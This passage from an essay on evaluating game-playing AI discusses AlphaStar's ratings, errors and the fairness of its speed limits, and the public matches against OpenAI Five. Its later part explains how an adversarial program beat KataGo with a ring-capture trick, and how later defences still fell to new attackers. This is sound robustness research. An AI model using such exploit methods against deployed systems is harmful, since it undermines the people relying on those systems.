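where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. They then found the rating that best fitted AlphaStar's results. To check the method, they applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, almost exactly the 6,336 that the game reported. The last column below uses the formula to predict how AlphaStar would do against a player with TLO's estimated rating.

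| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Predicted wins against a player rated 6,334 |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players, which leaves up to 180 above it. This is a strong result for a program that had to play all three races, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals. The ratings are also imprecise, because thirty games against evenly matched opponents determine a rating only to within about 250 points either way. AlphaStar's rating was higher with Protoss than with Terran, but it may not have been better at Protoss.

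The games revealed mistakes that don't show up in AlphaStar's ratings. Korzekwa mentions that AlphaStar blocked the way out of its own base with buildings and crowded its armies into dangerous narrow passages. A LessWrong post, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, describes a game in which AlphaStar trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran buildings can fly, so it only had to lift one out of the way, but it destroyed one and began to replace it before the units could leave. AlphaStar had evidently learned to place buildings and produce units, but not to consider how one affects the other.

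The same post argues that AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. As a result, its Terran and Protoss agents had little practice against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game, and they did worse against human Zerg players than against the other races. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from watching replays, and nobody has tested it by adding better Zerg opponents to the league.

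If AlphaStar's attacks were this predictable, people who played it repeatedly might have learned to beat it. The ladder games couldn't show whether this would happen. Vinyals and colleagues say they set up the games to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions, and didn't directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it over repeated games.

### Speed, precision and fairness

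When DeepMind announced the first results, it reported that AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, and suggested that better decisions had made the difference. Many viewers still thought that AlphaStar had won through speed. Five days later, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

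Korzekwa compared the recordings in more detail and found that, in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 495 actions per minute over its fastest five seconds, while MaNa averaged 615 over his. But MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when every action mattered.

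Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals to find out how fast people can act in combat. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders to the economy. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six. The exact figures are uncertain because Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle, but the difference is large enough that the December wins are poor evidence that AlphaStar made better decisions than its opponents.

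The ladder version was limited to 22 actions in five seconds. This doesn't translate directly into the game's own count of actions per minute, but AlphaStar was also slower than its human opponents by that measure. It averaged between 200 and 259, depending on its race, while they averaged between 234 and 317. The gap was larger at the top end, where AlphaStar's rate stayed below 823 for 99.9% of the time with every race, while the equivalent human figure was as high as 1,663. AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it sometimes reacted late because it decided in advance when to look next.

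DeepMind developed these limits with professional players and Blizzard staff. TLO approved them, writing that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not superhuman and that the game "feels very fair". TLO was by then a member of the AlphaStar team and an author of the paper, so this isn't an independent judgement. Korzekwa independently looked at suspected AlphaStar ladder games and found that the fastest bursts reached only 380 actions per minute and didn't happen in combat.

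AlphaStar still differed from human players in some ways. It could select any set of units anywhere on the map, and its aim was more accurate than a person's outside the camera view but less accurate within it. Vinyals and colleagues say that it didn't seem to exploit its extra abilities, probably because it had learned from human games.

The dispute is about more than speed and vision. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a match between a person and a program can be unfair. The table shows how they apply to AlphaStar.

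| Kind of fairness | How AlphaStar and its opponents differed |
|---|---|
| Input | AlphaStar received a list of units, and people looked at a screen |
| Output | AlphaStar sent exact commands, and people used a mouse and keyboard |
| Experience | The agents in the first matches had up to 200 years of practice |
| Knowledge | AlphaStar learned from human games, but TLO and MaNa couldn't study AlphaStar's games beforehand |
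| Computation | AlphaStar trained on hundreds of specialised chips, which nobody knows how to compare with a brain |
| Psychology | Only the people could get tired or nervous |
| Common sense | Only the people could use general knowledge about the world |

In matches between people, the rules usually deal only with the first two. If one chess player has studied more openings or stays calmer than another, spectators call it skill. When a computer has the same advantages, they may call it unfair. Kasparov complained that he hadn't been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games, while its makers had prepared openings especially for him. (None of that special preparation came up in the 1997 match.)

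Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match is impossible unless the program is essentially a human being, with a body and a human past. That seems right, but few uses of a match require complete fairness. A company that wants a program to control a power grid would welcome its speed. Someone who wants to know whether a program plans better than people do should care a great deal about whether it acts faster than they can, and hardly at all about whether it gets nervous. For comparing planning ability, the ladder games are much better evidence than the first matches.

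### When opponents can look for weaknesses

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five was tested in repeated play. An early one-on-one version beat a leading professional in 2017. The full team version lost to professionals at the main Dota 2 tournament of 2018, then beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

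That streak can't have been luck. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row would be far less than one in a billion billion. The team had found a weakness that hardly affected the overall win rate, and could keep exploiting it because OpenAI Five used the same policy from one game to the next.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. They trained a second program only to beat KataGo. Because KataGo stayed fixed during this training, the second program could learn to exploit its mistakes. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after far less training than KataGo had needed.

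In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a few of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses so many stones that it loses the game.

The attacking program beat KataGo, which beats human amateurs, but amateurs could easily beat the attacker because it wasn't good at Go in general. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned the attack from the recorded games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker hadn't trained against.

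Years of matches and millions of practice games had not revealed this weakness. Ordinary opponents have no reason to build such positions, and KataGo rarely built them when playing against itself. A high rating shows that a program does well against the opponents it has met, so a program can win a milestone match and still have even a simple weakness that nobody has found.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. The second trained attackers and defenders in alternating rounds, much as AlphaStar's league used exploiters. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board by self-attention. Some of the defences stopped known attacks. But when they trained a new attacker against each defended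 program, the attacker won most of its games, usually with another version of the ring.
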